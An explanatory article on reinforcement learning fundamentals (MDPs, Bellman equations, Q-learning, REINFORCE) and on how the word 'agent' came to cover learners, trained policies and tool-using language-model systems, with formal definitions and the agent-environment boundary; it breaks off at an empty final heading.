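# The word "agent" in reinforcement learning and the generality of learned policies

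## Environments, policies and learners

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and over many repetitions shifts towards actions that bring higher scores. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play backgammon and Atari video games, to make robots walk, and to adjust the large language models behind chatbots. They call whatever chooses the actions an "agent". People apply that word to an algorithm that is still learning, to the fixed network it produces, and to products built on such networks, and they disagree about whether the word implies anything about goals. Other research examines how well behaviour learned in one setting holds up in another. Both discussions rely on a few definitions.

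### The cycle of state, action and reward

The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), sets up the problem in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. It defines the agent as the "learner and decision maker" and the environment as everything outside the agent. Time runs in discrete steps. At step t, the agent receives a description of its situation, the state Sₜ, and selects an action Aₜ. One step later, the environment returns a number, the reward Rₜ₊₁, and a new state Sₜ₊₁. This produces the sequence S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, and so on. A step need not last a fixed amount of time. An action can be as small as setting the voltage on a robot's motor or as large as deciding to go to graduate school.

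A Markov decision process, or MDP, is an environment in which the current state and action settle the odds of everything that comes next. One function holds all of its behaviour:

p(s′, r | s, a) = the probability of reaching state s′ with reward r, after taking action a in state s

An MDP is finite if it has finitely many states, actions and rewards. The Markov property is the condition that, once the present state is known, earlier history adds nothing to predictions of the future. Sutton and Barto treat it as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. For example, a robot's state might be a battery reading of "high" or "low". If the battery drained faster after ten searches in a row, the reading alone would not satisfy the condition, and the designer would have to add a count of recent searches to the state.

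Real systems often receive less than the full state. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) gives the example of a maze in which only the view straight ahead is visible. A picture of a door could come from many places, and the right move may differ between them. Researchers call this kind of problem a partially observable MDP, and call what the system receives an observation. A good rule for acting usually needs some memory of earlier observations and actions, because the latest observation alone does not identify the state.

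### Policies, returns and values

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action a in each state s, usually written π(a | s). Under partial observation, the policy uses the history, or a summary of it, instead of the state. The definition doesn't specify how the rule works internally, so a two-row table and a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers can both be policies.

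To compare policies one needs a measure of success over time, and the measure is the return, the sum of rewards from the present onwards. Some tasks break into episodes, such as single games of chess, and a plain sum will do. Others go on without a natural end, and there a plain sum can grow to infinity, so later rewards count for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 distant rewards count almost fully. Murphy also interprets discounting as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step. With γ = 0.9, the interaction lasts about ten steps on average, and a steady reward of 1 per step gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

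The formal objective is to maximise the expected return. Sutton and Barto propose that this objective can capture everything we mean by goals, a claim they call the reward hypothesis.

The value of a state under a policy, v(s), is the return one should expect on average when starting in s and following that policy from then on. Because each return equals the next reward plus γ times the return that follows it, values obey a matching relation, the Bellman equation:

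v(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) × (r + γ v(s′))

The outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states and rewards. A state's value is the average reward on leaving it plus the discounted average value of the next state. For a fixed policy in a finite MDP with γ below 1, this gives one linear equation per state, and the equations have exactly one solution.

### A robot that collects cans

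Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a mobile robot that picks up empty soda cans in an office. Separate components handle navigation and the gripper. The reinforcement learning part makes only the high-level decisions, based on whether the battery charge is high or low. It can have the robot search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, return home to recharge. If a search drains a low battery completely, someone has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3, and the battery returns to high.

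The textbook uses letters for most of the quantities. Suppose that a search brings in 2 cans on average and a wait brings in 1, that a battery that is high when a search starts stays high with probability 0.8, and that γ = 0.9. β is the probability that a low battery lasts through a search.

| Charge | Action | Next charge | Probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high | 0.8 | 2 |
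| high | search | low | 0.2 | 2 |
| high | wait | high | 1 | 1 |
| low | wait | low | 1 | 1 |
| low | recharge | high | 1 | 0 |
| low | search | low | β | 2 |
| low | search | high, after a rescue | 1 − β | −3 |

Take the policy "search when high, recharge when low". Its two Bellman equations are

v(high) = 2 + 0.9 × (0.8 v(high) + 0.2 v(low))

v(low) = 0 + 0.9 v(high)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives v(high) = 2 + 0.72 v(high) + 0.162 v(high) = 2 + 0.882 v(high). So v(high) = 2/0.118, about 16.9, and v(low) is about 15.3. The policy of always waiting satisfies v = 1 + 0.9v in either state, so its value is 10.

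Searching on a high battery and recharging on a low one is an optimal policy unless the battery is reliable enough that β is above about 0.86. Waiting once on a high battery and then returning to the policy has a value of 1 + 0.9 × 16.9, or about 16.3, which is less than the 16.9 from following the policy throughout. On a low battery, recharging has a value of about 15.3, compared with about 14.7 for waiting once and roughly 12.3 + 3.5β for searching once. Searching is therefore better than recharging only if β is above about 0.86. Checking these single changes is enough because, in a finite MDP, if none of them improves on the policy, no other policy has a higher value in any state.

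The quantities in that check are called action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Anyone who has the action values of an optimal policy can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value in each state, without knowing any of the probabilities in the table.

### How experience changes a policy

The calculation above needed those probabilities, but a reinforcement learning algorithm usually doesn't have them and learns from samples of actions taken and rewards received. Even when the probabilities are known, solving the problem exactly quickly becomes impractical as the number of states grows. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving its Bellman equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day.

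Q-learning estimates the optimal action values directly. It starts with arbitrary numbers, say zero for every state and action, and after each step from s to s′ it corrects a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × (r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The step size η controls how far the entry moves. The bracketed term is the difference between a new estimate and the old one, where the new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted best value currently recorded for the next state. Suppose η = 0.1 and the robot searches on a high battery, gathers 2 cans and still has a high battery. The entry for searching goes from 0 to 0.2. If this happens again, the new estimate is 2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 2.18, and the entry moves to 0.398. Over a long run in which the battery sometimes goes low, the entry approaches 16.9 (for β below the threshold found earlier).

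The table determines the policy, which is to take the action with the highest entry for the current state. During training the algorithm sometimes picks an action at random instead, because it can't correct the entry for an action it never tries. Murphy states that the table provably converges to the optimal values if the algorithm visits every state-action pair infinitely often and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. For large problems, a neural network replaces the table, taking the state as input and producing an estimate for each action. The convergence guarantee then no longer holds, and training can diverge.

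Policy-gradient methods skip the table of values and adjust the policy itself. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers, or weights, of a network that computes π(a | s). The simplest method of this family, REINFORCE, runs the policy for a whole episode and then applies, for each step k of it,

θ ← θ + η γᵏ⁻¹ Gₖ ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ)

Here Gₖ is the return from step k onwards. The last factor, the gradient, is the direction of weight change that makes the action just taken more likely. A positive return therefore makes the action more likely, with a stronger effect for larger returns, and a negative return makes it less likely.

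For example, suppose the robot's policy has two weights for the high-battery state, a score for searching and a score for waiting. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Both scores start at 0, so each action has probability one half. If the first action drawn in an episode is "search", the return that follows is 10, and η is 0.01, the update raises the score for searching to 0.05 and lowers the score for waiting to −0.05. The probability of searching rises from 0.5 to about 0.525.

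If the policy had drawn "wait" and received the same return of 10, the update would have favoured waiting by just as much. Single updates are noisy, and the policy comes to favour searching only because searching earns higher returns on average over many episodes. To reduce the noise, practitioners subtract a baseline from the return, commonly an estimate of the state's value. An action then becomes more likely only when the return is better than usual for that state. Methods that learn this estimate alongside the policy are called "actor-critic" methods, where the actor is the policy and the critic is the value estimate.

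### What remains when training stops

Murphy's general model of such systems separates the policy, with its weights θ, from the learning algorithm, a function that computes new weights from the old weights and the latest experience. The learning algorithm may run on a slower time scale than the choice of actions. The learner is the whole arrangement, including the update rule, step size, value estimates and any store of past experience, and it changes its policy in response to what happens.

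Engineers usually stop updating the weights at some point, and the result is a trained policy. With a policy-gradient method, the policy consists of a network and a rule for drawing actions from the network's outputs. The network computes a score for each action from an observation, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the rule draws an action using those probabilities. (For continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, the network typically outputs the parameters of a bell curve, and the action is drawn from that.) With Q-learning, the rule is to take the action with the highest estimated value. The trained policy doesn't use the critic, the update rule or, unless the designers included it in the observation, the reward that shaped the weights during training.

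A trained policy can still have memory. A recurrent network, for instance, carries an internal state from one step to the next, so its behaviour may depend on everything it has received during an episode even though its weights are fixed. Something is a learner in the sense used here if its update rule is still running, and varied behaviour alone does not show that it is.

The trained policy for the can-collecting robot has two rules, which are to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. As long as the battery and the office stay the same, a robot following this fixed policy would make the same choices as one with a learner still running that had settled on those rules. If the robot were moved to an office where searching was no longer worthwhile, a running learner could revise its estimates, but a robot following the fixed policy would keep searching whenever its battery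 was high.

Even in the original setting, training may have covered less than the results suggest. Sutton and Barto write that TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, played with exceptional skill but possibly chose badly in a large fraction of all backgammon positions, because those positions never came up in games against experts. Reinforcement learning concentrates on states that occur often, which is a large part of why it works at all on problems of this size.

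Sutton and Barto's definition fits the learner, since it requires something that both learns and decides. In practice, people also call TD-Gammon, the robot's two-line table and frozen networks in general "agents". What does "agent" refer to here? And how far does what a policy learned in training carry over to circumstances it was not trained on?

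## How reinforcement learning came to speak of agents

Some of the founding papers of reinforcement learning do not use the word "agent". *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, a December 1989 conference paper by Barto, Sutton and Watkins, describes the same cycle of states, actions and rewards that Sutton and Barto's textbook later used. It calls whatever selects the actions a "decision maker" (DM) and a program that improves its own choices a "learning system". Its example is a 1983 program, an early actor-critic method, that balances a pole on a moving cart. The paper describes the program's two parts as neuron-like elements.

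The term "decision maker" belongs to the mathematics of sequential decisions, but reinforcement learning also draws on a tradition in which the thing that acts is an animal or a nerve cell. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning: Connections, Surprises, Challenges*, recalls that he joined the work in the late 1970s to assess the physiologist Harry Klopf's hypothesis that single neurons act to maximise a local analogue of pleasure. Barto and his colleagues connected this with the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which holds that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in a situation where satisfaction followed it.

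Watkins also started from animals. In the summary of his doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), which introduced Q-learning, he asks how animals could learn the best behavioural policies from their own experience. He argues that a Markov decision process is a good general model of an animal's choices. He doesn't use the word "agent" in the summary, but he may use it elsewhere in the thesis.

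The word does appear in Watkins's later account of the period, where he recalls wondering what would happen if "a small animal or agent" lived inside a Markov decision process without knowing its structure. But he wrote this after Barto and Sutton had won the Turing Award, when the word had long been standard, so it isn't good evidence of how he put the question in the 1980s. Retellings by other people have the same problem. Mark Humphrys, in a doctoral thesis of the later 1990s, describes Watkins's method as something an agent does in a world, and a reader who knew the method only from that thesis would naturally assume Watkins had used the word himself. Firmer evidence comes from 1992, when Watkins and Peter Dayan published a proof that Q-learning converges and introduced it as a simple way for agents to learn to act optimally.

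### Kaelbling's learning agents

By then Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist at Stanford and the company Teleos Research, had been writing about reinforcement learning in terms of agents for several years. *A Formal Framework for Learning in Embedded Systems* (Kaelbling, 1989) discusses the problems that a "learning agent" must cope with, such as noise. Her longer paper "Foundations of Learning in Autonomous Agents", dated 13 October 1989, is an appendix to *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990), a report for the US Air Force that also lists a talk she gave in 1988 under the paper's title. So she used the word before her 1990 thesis, *Learning in Embedded Systems*, and before the 1989 conference paper that refers to decision makers, though she was not necessarily the first to use it.

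Kaelbling's example is a robot with two wheels and two light sensors. It can stop, go forward, go backward or turn either way, and it can tell whether the light is brighter on the left, brighter on the right or about equal. It receives high reinforcement, her word for reward, when the average light at its sensors increases. The robot therefore does best by turning towards the brighter side and going forward when the two sides match. It has to learn this mapping from sensor readings to actions by trial and error.

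Her formal model describes an agent with four items:

- the set of inputs it can receive
- a function that determines which input it receives in each state of the world
- a reinforcement function, which assigns a number to each state
- a behaviour, which maps the stream of inputs so far to an action

A behaviour in this sense may or may not learn. Kaelbling remarks that calling a program a learner is just a particular way of looking at a program with internal state. If parts of that state eventually settle at fixed or slowly changing values, one can say the program has learned, and she calls what results from fixing those values the "learned behavior".

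In Kaelbling's 1989 scheme, a "learning behavior" has three parts: a starting internal state, a rule for updating that state after each experience, and a rule for choosing an action from the current state and input. In Q-learning, for example, the internal state is the table of estimates, and freezing it leaves the learned behaviour, which this report has been calling a trained policy. Kaelbling had separate names for things that people now often call by one name. She used "agent" for what has a behaviour, whether or not that behaviour still changes.

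Kaelbling took the word from research on robots and planning. In the Air Force report, her colleague Stanley Rosenschein describes the mainstream approach of the time, in which a designer gives an agent symbolic beliefs and goals and the agent deduces from them what to do. He and Kaelbling wanted robots that could react faster than such deduction allowed, but they still wrote of agents with information and goals. In the autumn of 1989, Rosenschein was running a seminar series at Stanford called "Models of Rational Agency" with the computer scientist Martha Pollack and the philosopher Michael Bratman. The word was therefore associated with belief and intention when Kaelbling applied it to trial-and-error learning, although her definition of a behaviour requires neither.

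### Sutton's change of wording

Sutton's vocabulary changes over his papers on a design called Dyna. A Dyna program learns by trial and error while building a model of its environment, so that it can practise on the model between real steps. Sutton calls such a program a "system" in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, a 1990 conference summary, and treats the policy as one of its components. In his 1991 paper on Dyna, he describes the loop of acting, observing and learning as a standard reinforcement learning agent. He uses the phrase "autonomous learning agent" in his 1992 editorial for a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*.

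The system Sutton had renamed was a complete learner. In one of the 1990 experiments, he let three versions of Dyna learn a short route through a maze, then blocked that route after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. Two of the versions reliably found the new route after about 800 more steps. They could do this because they were still updating their estimates and their model of the maze.

In the 1990 paper, Sutton thanks Kaelbling, among others, for her contributions. They were evidently in contact, but an acknowledgement isn't evidence that he took the word "agent" from her, and many people in artificial intelligence were using it by then. Not everyone in reinforcement learning adopted the word at the same time. Thirty years later, Barto still mostly writes "RL system" in his memoir.

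Engineers who design thermostats and autopilots call the device that makes decisions a "controller" and what it acts on the "controlled system" or "plant". In a footnote to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto explain that they use "agent", "environment" and "action" instead of "controller", "controlled system" and "control signal" because their terms "are meaningful to a wider audience".

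They chose "agent" for readability. They don't claim that an agent has some property that a controller lacks, and replacing "agent" with "controller" throughout their chapter wouldn't change any equation. But the footnote explains only the wording of a textbook, not why people first adopted the word. The footnote is in the second edition, published in 2018, and even the first edition came out in 1998, nine years after Kaelbling's papers.

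### Agents elsewhere in artificial intelligence

The wider audience had already met the word in other senses. A familiar account credits John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, with the idea of a software agent in the 1950s, and his colleague Oliver Selfridge with the name. The account comes from a 1984 article by the computer scientist Alan Kay, who described a program that would accept a goal, carry out the details and ask for advice when it got stuck. Kay was recalling events from some thirty years earlier, and the written record starts later than the 1950s. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, gives a 1973 paper by Carl Hewitt and two colleagues as the first indexed publication. They defined an "actor", a unit of computation, as an active agent that plays a role on cue according to a script, whereas Kay's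 agent works out the details for itself.

The number of definitions grew quickly in the 1990s. According to Bent, an agent in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook is expected to operate autonomously, perceive its environment, persist over a long period, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals. The textbook also gives a much broader definition, under which anything that perceives its environment and acts on it is an agent. A thermostat fits the broader definition but doesn't meet most of the earlier requirements.

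Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, also writing in 1995, distinguished a weak and a stronger notion of an agent. Under the weak notion, an agent acts autonomously, interacts with other agents, responds promptly to its surroundings and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. The stronger notion adds human-like properties, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. They saw no great harm in the lack of an agreed definition, but warned that "agent" might become a "noise term" if nobody discussed the matter. Four years later, a textbook edited by Gerhard Weiss reported that there was still no agreement, except that autonomy was central.

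A reinforcement learning program fits some of these definitions better than others. Sutton's Dyna programs perceived a maze, acted in it and adapted when it changed. They did not create goals, since Sutton set the reward, and they had no other agents to interact with. They were agents in Sutton and Barto's sense, but that does not establish whether they were agents in Wooldridge and Jennings's sense.

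### Did "agent" mean the policy?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who argues against calling trained policies agents, states that people already called policies agents by 1995. The early texts only partly support this, because each uses one word for the whole system and another for the rule that selects its actions.

| Text | Whole system | Rule that selects actions |
|---|---|---|
| Barto and colleagues, 1989 | decision maker, learning system | policy |
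| Kaelbling, 1989 | agent | behavior |
| Sutton, 1990 | system | policy |
| *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, 2018 | agent | policy |

None of these authors uses "agent" as another name for the rule, but several early definitions allow an agent that runs a fixed rule. In a paper of October 1989, Kaelbling writes that a program isn't intrinsically better for learning. She prefers agents that learn partly because someone would otherwise have to reprogram the agent completely for each new environment, so she still calls a program an agent when it needs reprogramming. A set of formal definitions that Bent dates to 1993 includes "reflexive" agents, which behave in a stimulus-response fashion.

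Turner is right if he means that authors before 1995 were willing to call a robot with a fixed policy an agent. These texts don't support him if he means that they called the policy itself an agent, though a handful of papers can't rule out that others did. A robot with motors and a battery is clearly more than its policy. But when a program that plays a video game stops learning, little of it remains besides the policy, so it is easy to start calling the policy the agent.

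The 2015 paper on the deep Q-network uses "agent" for both the learner and the policy it has learned. In it, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at the company DeepMind reported a program that learned dozens of Atari games from the screen image and the score. Their abstract presents a "novel artificial agent" that can learn successful policies, so the agent there is the learner, as in the older texts. But they name this agent after its network, and where they explain how they measured its scores, they write of "trained agents" that played each game thirty times. The network's weights no longer changed during those games, so the scores came from a fixed network and a rule that mostly chose the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally picked one at random.

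The meaning of "agent" could change without anyone deciding to change it. Training a large network takes days or weeks on expensive machines, and researchers usually stop training before they measure the result, publish it or share it. People then work with and compare the trained network. In Kaelbling's terms, this network is a learned behaviour, and "trained agent" is a natural shorthand for it.

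### Language models that use tools

The most recent sense of the word comes from large language models, networks that produce text by predicting what comes next. Bent describes how researchers first added these models to existing reinforcement learning experiments, to plan or to interpret instructions, and then began to apply the word to systems built around a language model. Companies adopted this usage. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines agents as systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools. LangChain, which makes software for building such systems, defines an agent as a system that uses a language model to decide an application's control flow, meaning which steps run and in what order.

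In a typical system of this kind, ordinary software called the harness sends the model a task and descriptions of the available tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code. The model produces text that requests a tool. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the harness stops it. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far can be described as the history, the request as the action and the tool's result as the observation. But the system can run without receiving any reward, and the model's weights normally don't change while it runs.

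"Agent" here usually refers to the model and the harness together. Few people would call the same model an agent when it answers a single question without tools. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher whom Bent quotes, describes a range with a grey zone in the middle. He puts prompting a model once at the clear "not an agent" end, and a system that takes high-level instructions, plans, uses tools and works through many steps at the other. Ng's distinction doesn't involve learning, which was half of what Sutton and Barto meant by "agent".

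Sutton himself stresses the difference in an interview with Patel, objecting that language models learn from examples of what a person did in a given situation, whereas he wants machines that learn from what happens when they act. This fairly describes how models learn to imitate text, but it leaves out the further training by reinforcement learning that many models now receive, in which rewards depend on their own outputs. Even after this training, the product people use is generally a trained policy inside a harness.

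The linguistic study *From tool to partner* traces the phrase "AI agent" through Springer Nature publications from 1970 to 2026 by extracting the verbs and roles that accompany it. It finds that the phrase gradually shifted from describing a bounded, rule-based tool to describing a partner in a social setting, with safety and alignment among the newer themes. Because the publications cover artificial intelligence in general and come from a single publisher, the study can't show when usage changed within reinforcement learning. It does suggest that readers of recent texts read more into the word "agent" than Sutton and Barto's footnote implies.

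### Bent's proposal to redefine the word

Bent thinks the word's accumulated meanings now do harm. She points to two papers from the same 2024 conference, both with "agent" in the title. One describes a hierarchy of language models that makes medical decisions, and the other describes programs that learn hide-and-seek and treasure hunting by reinforcement learning. Tests built for one kind of agent may not suit the other, and benchmark designers seldom state which kind they mean. She also fears that policymakers will adopt unsuitable definitions, and cites an advocacy group's definition that already appears in policy writing. These are good examples of confusion, but she doesn't measure how often it leads to a failed replication or a bad rule.

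Bent proposes three minimum requirements:

- **Environmental impact.** The system takes actions that alter its environment in a lasting and observable way.
- **Goal-directed behaviour.** It pursues objectives through planning and execution over several steps, and its goals adapt to the environment. Optimising a fixed target is not enough.
- **State awareness.** It keeps and updates a representation of its environment that persists between interactions.

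She then grades any system that qualifies on five scales: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, coherence over time, learning and autonomy. She calls the overall degree "agenticness" to distinguish it from "agency" in the philosophical sense of acting intentionally.

A standard robot vacuum cleaner counts as an agent under Bent's definition. She places it at the lowest level for interaction and goals, and at the middle level for coherence over time, because it stores a map and a cleaning history. It ranks weakest on learning because it can't improve with experience, but learning isn't one of the definition's three requirements. A trained policy can therefore be part of an agent.

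The can-collecting robot's two-rule policy would not qualify, since it keeps no record and does not plan. More surprisingly, a program still learning those rules by Q-learning also seems to fail, because it maximises a fixed measure of return and looks up its actions in a table rather than planning them. Bent's second requirement would thus exclude a standard example of a reinforcement learning agent. Sutton's Dyna programs come closer, since they plan with a learned model, but they too maximise a fixed reward.

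The main objection Bent considers, which she associates with Ng, is that the definition should stay broad because a strict boundary could discourage new approaches and shut out valuable work. She accepts that a loose term can help people explore different ideas under one name, but still thinks the field needs a boundary. The objection is stronger for reinforcement learning, where a strict definition would be unusually disruptive because decades of papers and textbooks use the word for things that would no longer qualify.

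Her five scales don't depend on that boundary. The medical paper and the hide-and-seek paper could each report whether its system learns while running, what the system remembers and how much it does without supervision. Readers could then compare the two systems without first agreeing on which is an agent.

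## What the formal definition of an agent requires

Bent's definition would exclude a program that learns by Q-learning. Theorists of reinforcement learning use a much looser definition, which admits almost anything that selects actions. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, begin with an interface, which is a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations. A history is the sequence of actions and observations exchanged so far. They then define an agent and an environment as two functions:

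agent: history → a probability for each action

environment: history and latest action → a probability for each observation

The two functions alternate. The agent function gives the probability of each possible next action, and the environment function gives the probability of each observation that could follow. The action and observation that occur are then added to the history.

This definition does not require an agent to learn, to perform well, or to have a goal, a plan or a model of the environment. Abel and colleagues introduce the reward function separately, and their framework works the same whether the reward is computed inside the agent or arrives with the observations. They introduce maximisation only when they state the reinforcement learning problem, in which the designer must find, among the available agents, the one that performs best in a chosen environment.

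Other authors call the same function a history-based policy, and Kaelbling called it a behaviour. In a second 2023 paper, *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues write that there is "no real distinction between an agent and a policy". So at least some theorists now deliberately merge two things that Kaelbling and Sutton named separately.

### Three ways to play a two-armed bandit

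A two-armed bandit is a gambling machine with two levers. Each lever pays 1 with a fixed probability that the player doesn't know, and otherwise pays 0. The actions are "left" and "right", and the observations are the rewards, 1 and 0. Suppose the player pulls left and gets 0, then right and gets 1, then right again and gets 0. The table shows the next action under each of three simple rules, both for this history and for the same history with another left pull that paid 0.

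| Rule | After left 0, right 1, right 0 | After a further left 0 | What it must remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | left | left | nothing |
| Stay after a win, switch after a loss | left | right | which lever to pull next |
| Choose the better average | right | right | wins and pulls for each lever |

The averages after three pulls are 0 for left and one half for right, so the third rule chooses right. (It also needs a way to start, such as trying each lever once.)

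All three rules are agents because each gives an action for every possible history. The definition doesn't require an agent to learn from results. Its actions can depend on the history in other ways, or not at all. The definition therefore includes both "choose the better average", which most people would say learns something about the levers, and "always left", which most people would say does not. "Always left" must even give an action for histories in which the right lever was pulled, although following the rule would never produce them.

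A Q-learning program fits the definition in the same way. Its initial table and the history since then determine its current table, which determines the probabilities of its next action. The whole learning process is therefore one fixed function from histories to action probabilities. The policy that remains after learning stops is another such function.

Real machines can't store histories of unlimited length, so Abel and colleagues also define a bounded agent. It has a finite set of internal states, a starting state, a rule for updating the state after each action and observation, and a policy that gives the probability of each action in the current state. "Always left" needs one state, and "stay after a win, switch after a loss" needs two. A bounded agent can't follow "choose the better average" exactly, because the counts it must keep grow without limit, so a computer would have to approximate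 it.

The policy is again only one part of a bounded agent. But the definition still doesn't treat learning as a separate part, because the internal state includes memory, weights and everything else about the agent. Recording the last observation and retraining a network are both state updates. Kaelbling made much the same point about programs with internal state in 1989.

A narrower definition could at least exclude rules that ignore everything they receive. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) measure how much observations influence an agent's later actions, which they call plasticity, and how much its actions influence later observations, which is known as empowerment. They speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if it has some of each. "Always left" has no plasticity, so it would no longer qualify. "Stay after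 a win, switch after a loss" would qualify as long as the levers pay at different rates, and so would most trained networks. This requirement therefore doesn't separate learners from fixed rules either.

Oddly, the proposal would also count the gambling machine as an agent if the player has some plasticity and some empowerment. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals the environment's plasticity, so the machine must have some of each too. They point out that their definitions are symmetric, so swapping actions and observations turns every agent into an environment.

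### Learning as switching between fixed rules

Researchers in continual reinforcement learning, which studies learners that never stop adapting, try to restore the difference between learning and following a fixed rule. In their paper, Abel and colleagues choose a set of agents as a "basis" and describe other agents as switching between its members, with a learning rule that selects one member for each history. An agent can reach the basis, meaning that its search can end, if there is some possible history after which it behaves like a single member forever. An agent that switches between members and can never settle in this way is a continual learning agent relative to that basis.

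Suppose a basis has two members, "always left" and "always right", and each lever gives a reward on some pulls but not others. An agent that stays after a win and switches after a loss can never settle on one lever, because another loss is always possible. It is therefore a continual learning agent relative to this basis.

"Choose the better average" has already settled by the end of the three-pull history. Its average for the left lever is 0 and will stay there unless it pulls that lever again. Its average for the right lever will always be above 0, because that lever has given a reward once. The rule will therefore pull right forever, even if the left lever is much better. It is not a continual learning agent relative to this basis, although it is the rule that keeps records and compares results.

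Whether an agent counts as a continual learning agent also depends on the basis. If "stay after a win, switch after a loss" is added to the basis, it no longer counts, because it behaves like one member from the start. Abel and colleagues prove that for any agent, there are infinitely many bases that don't contain it but whose members it can be described as switching between.

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* considers the objection that its definition is empty because the choice of basis is arbitrary. It replies that any definition of continual learning probably needs some arbitrary point of reference, and that in practice a system's design narrows the choice. For a neural network, the natural basis contains every possible setting of the weights, and the learning rule is the procedure that selects new weights after each experience.

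This basis makes it possible again to distinguish a learner from a trained policy, because a learner moves between members of the basis, either forever or until it converges, while a trained policy is a single member. But choosing this basis requires knowing how the system is built and which of its numbers count as weights, whereas the original definition ignored how an agent works. Abel and colleagues also show that, even for a given basis, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a given agent can reach it.

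"A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning" defines a problem as continual reinforcement learning if all of the best agents for it are continual learning agents. Its example is a grid world with ten versions, each with its own walls and rewards. At each step, the world switches version with probability 0.001, and the program can't observe which version is active. Averaged over 250 runs, Q-learning with a constant step size of 0.1 earned more reward than Q-learning with a step size that shrank to zero. The paper calls this unsurprising, since a program that stops adapting will eventually be using a policy suited to the wrong version.

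### Where the agent ends

The definition takes the interface as given, so someone first has to decide which signals are actions and which are observations. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto's general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment. A robot's motors, joints and sensors are therefore usually part of the environment, even though they are inside the robot's body, and so are an animal's muscles and skeleton. For the can-collecting robot, the environment also includes the components for navigation and gripping.

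Sutton and Barto also place the computation of the reward outside the agent, even when it physically takes place inside a robot, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. The boundary limits only what the agent controls, so an agent may know exactly how its environment works. The problem can still be difficult, just as a person can understand how a Rubik's Cube turns without being able to solve it.

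Sutton and Barto use an exercise about driving to show how many places the boundary between agent and environment could go. The actions could be movements of the steering wheel, accelerator and brake. They could also be the turning forces on the tyres, the muscle twitches that move the driver's limbs, or choices of where to drive. Sutton and Barto ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether the choice is free. They leave the answer to the reader, but elsewhere in the chapter they write that the boundary can go in different places for different purposes. In practice, a designer sets the boundary by choosing the states, actions and rewards for a task.

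The choice of what counts as a step affects what a given formula means. Under Murphy's interpretation of discounting, γ = 0.9 corresponds to an interaction that lasts ten steps on average. That is ten journeys if each step is a choice of destination, but only one second if each step is a muscle movement lasting a tenth of a second.

The boundary also depends on which agent one is describing. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats other agents as part of the studied agent's environment, alongside wind and gravity, but each of those agents would draw the boundary differently. Designers can have trouble deciding which side of the boundary even a single camera belongs on. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) characterises a bounded agent by three items, including the function that determines what signals it receives, yet it treats the camera, which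 performs that function, as a part of the environment that the designer chooses.

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that moving the boundary can change quantities that researchers usually treat as facts about the problem. Programs that play Atari games commonly shrink the screen image before passing it to a network. One can treat the shrinking as part of the environment or part of the agent. The program runs identically either way, but the optimal action values generally differ, because the full image may distinguish situations that look the same in the smaller one.

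Jiang's simplest example has two equally likely situations, A and B, and a single action that gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The program can't tell A from B and estimates that the action is worth 0.5. If we describe the environment as hiding the difference, there is only one situation and the estimate is right. If we describe the agent as receiving the difference and then discarding it, there are two situations and the estimate is wrong by 0.5 in each. A standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 under the first description, but only −0.5 under the second. The actual average is 0.5 under both.

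The best policy can change as well. Suppose there is a second action, which pays 0 in A and 1 in B. If the agent can tell A from B, the optimal policy always picks the action that pays 1. If it can't, no policy can average more than 0.5, and always picking the same action is optimal.

Always picking the same action earns 0.5 on average under both descriptions. Jiang points out that the expected return of any fixed policy, from the usual starting conditions, doesn't depend on the boundary, because one can estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging. However, redrawing the boundary may change whether the policy is optimal.

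### Goals and internal parts

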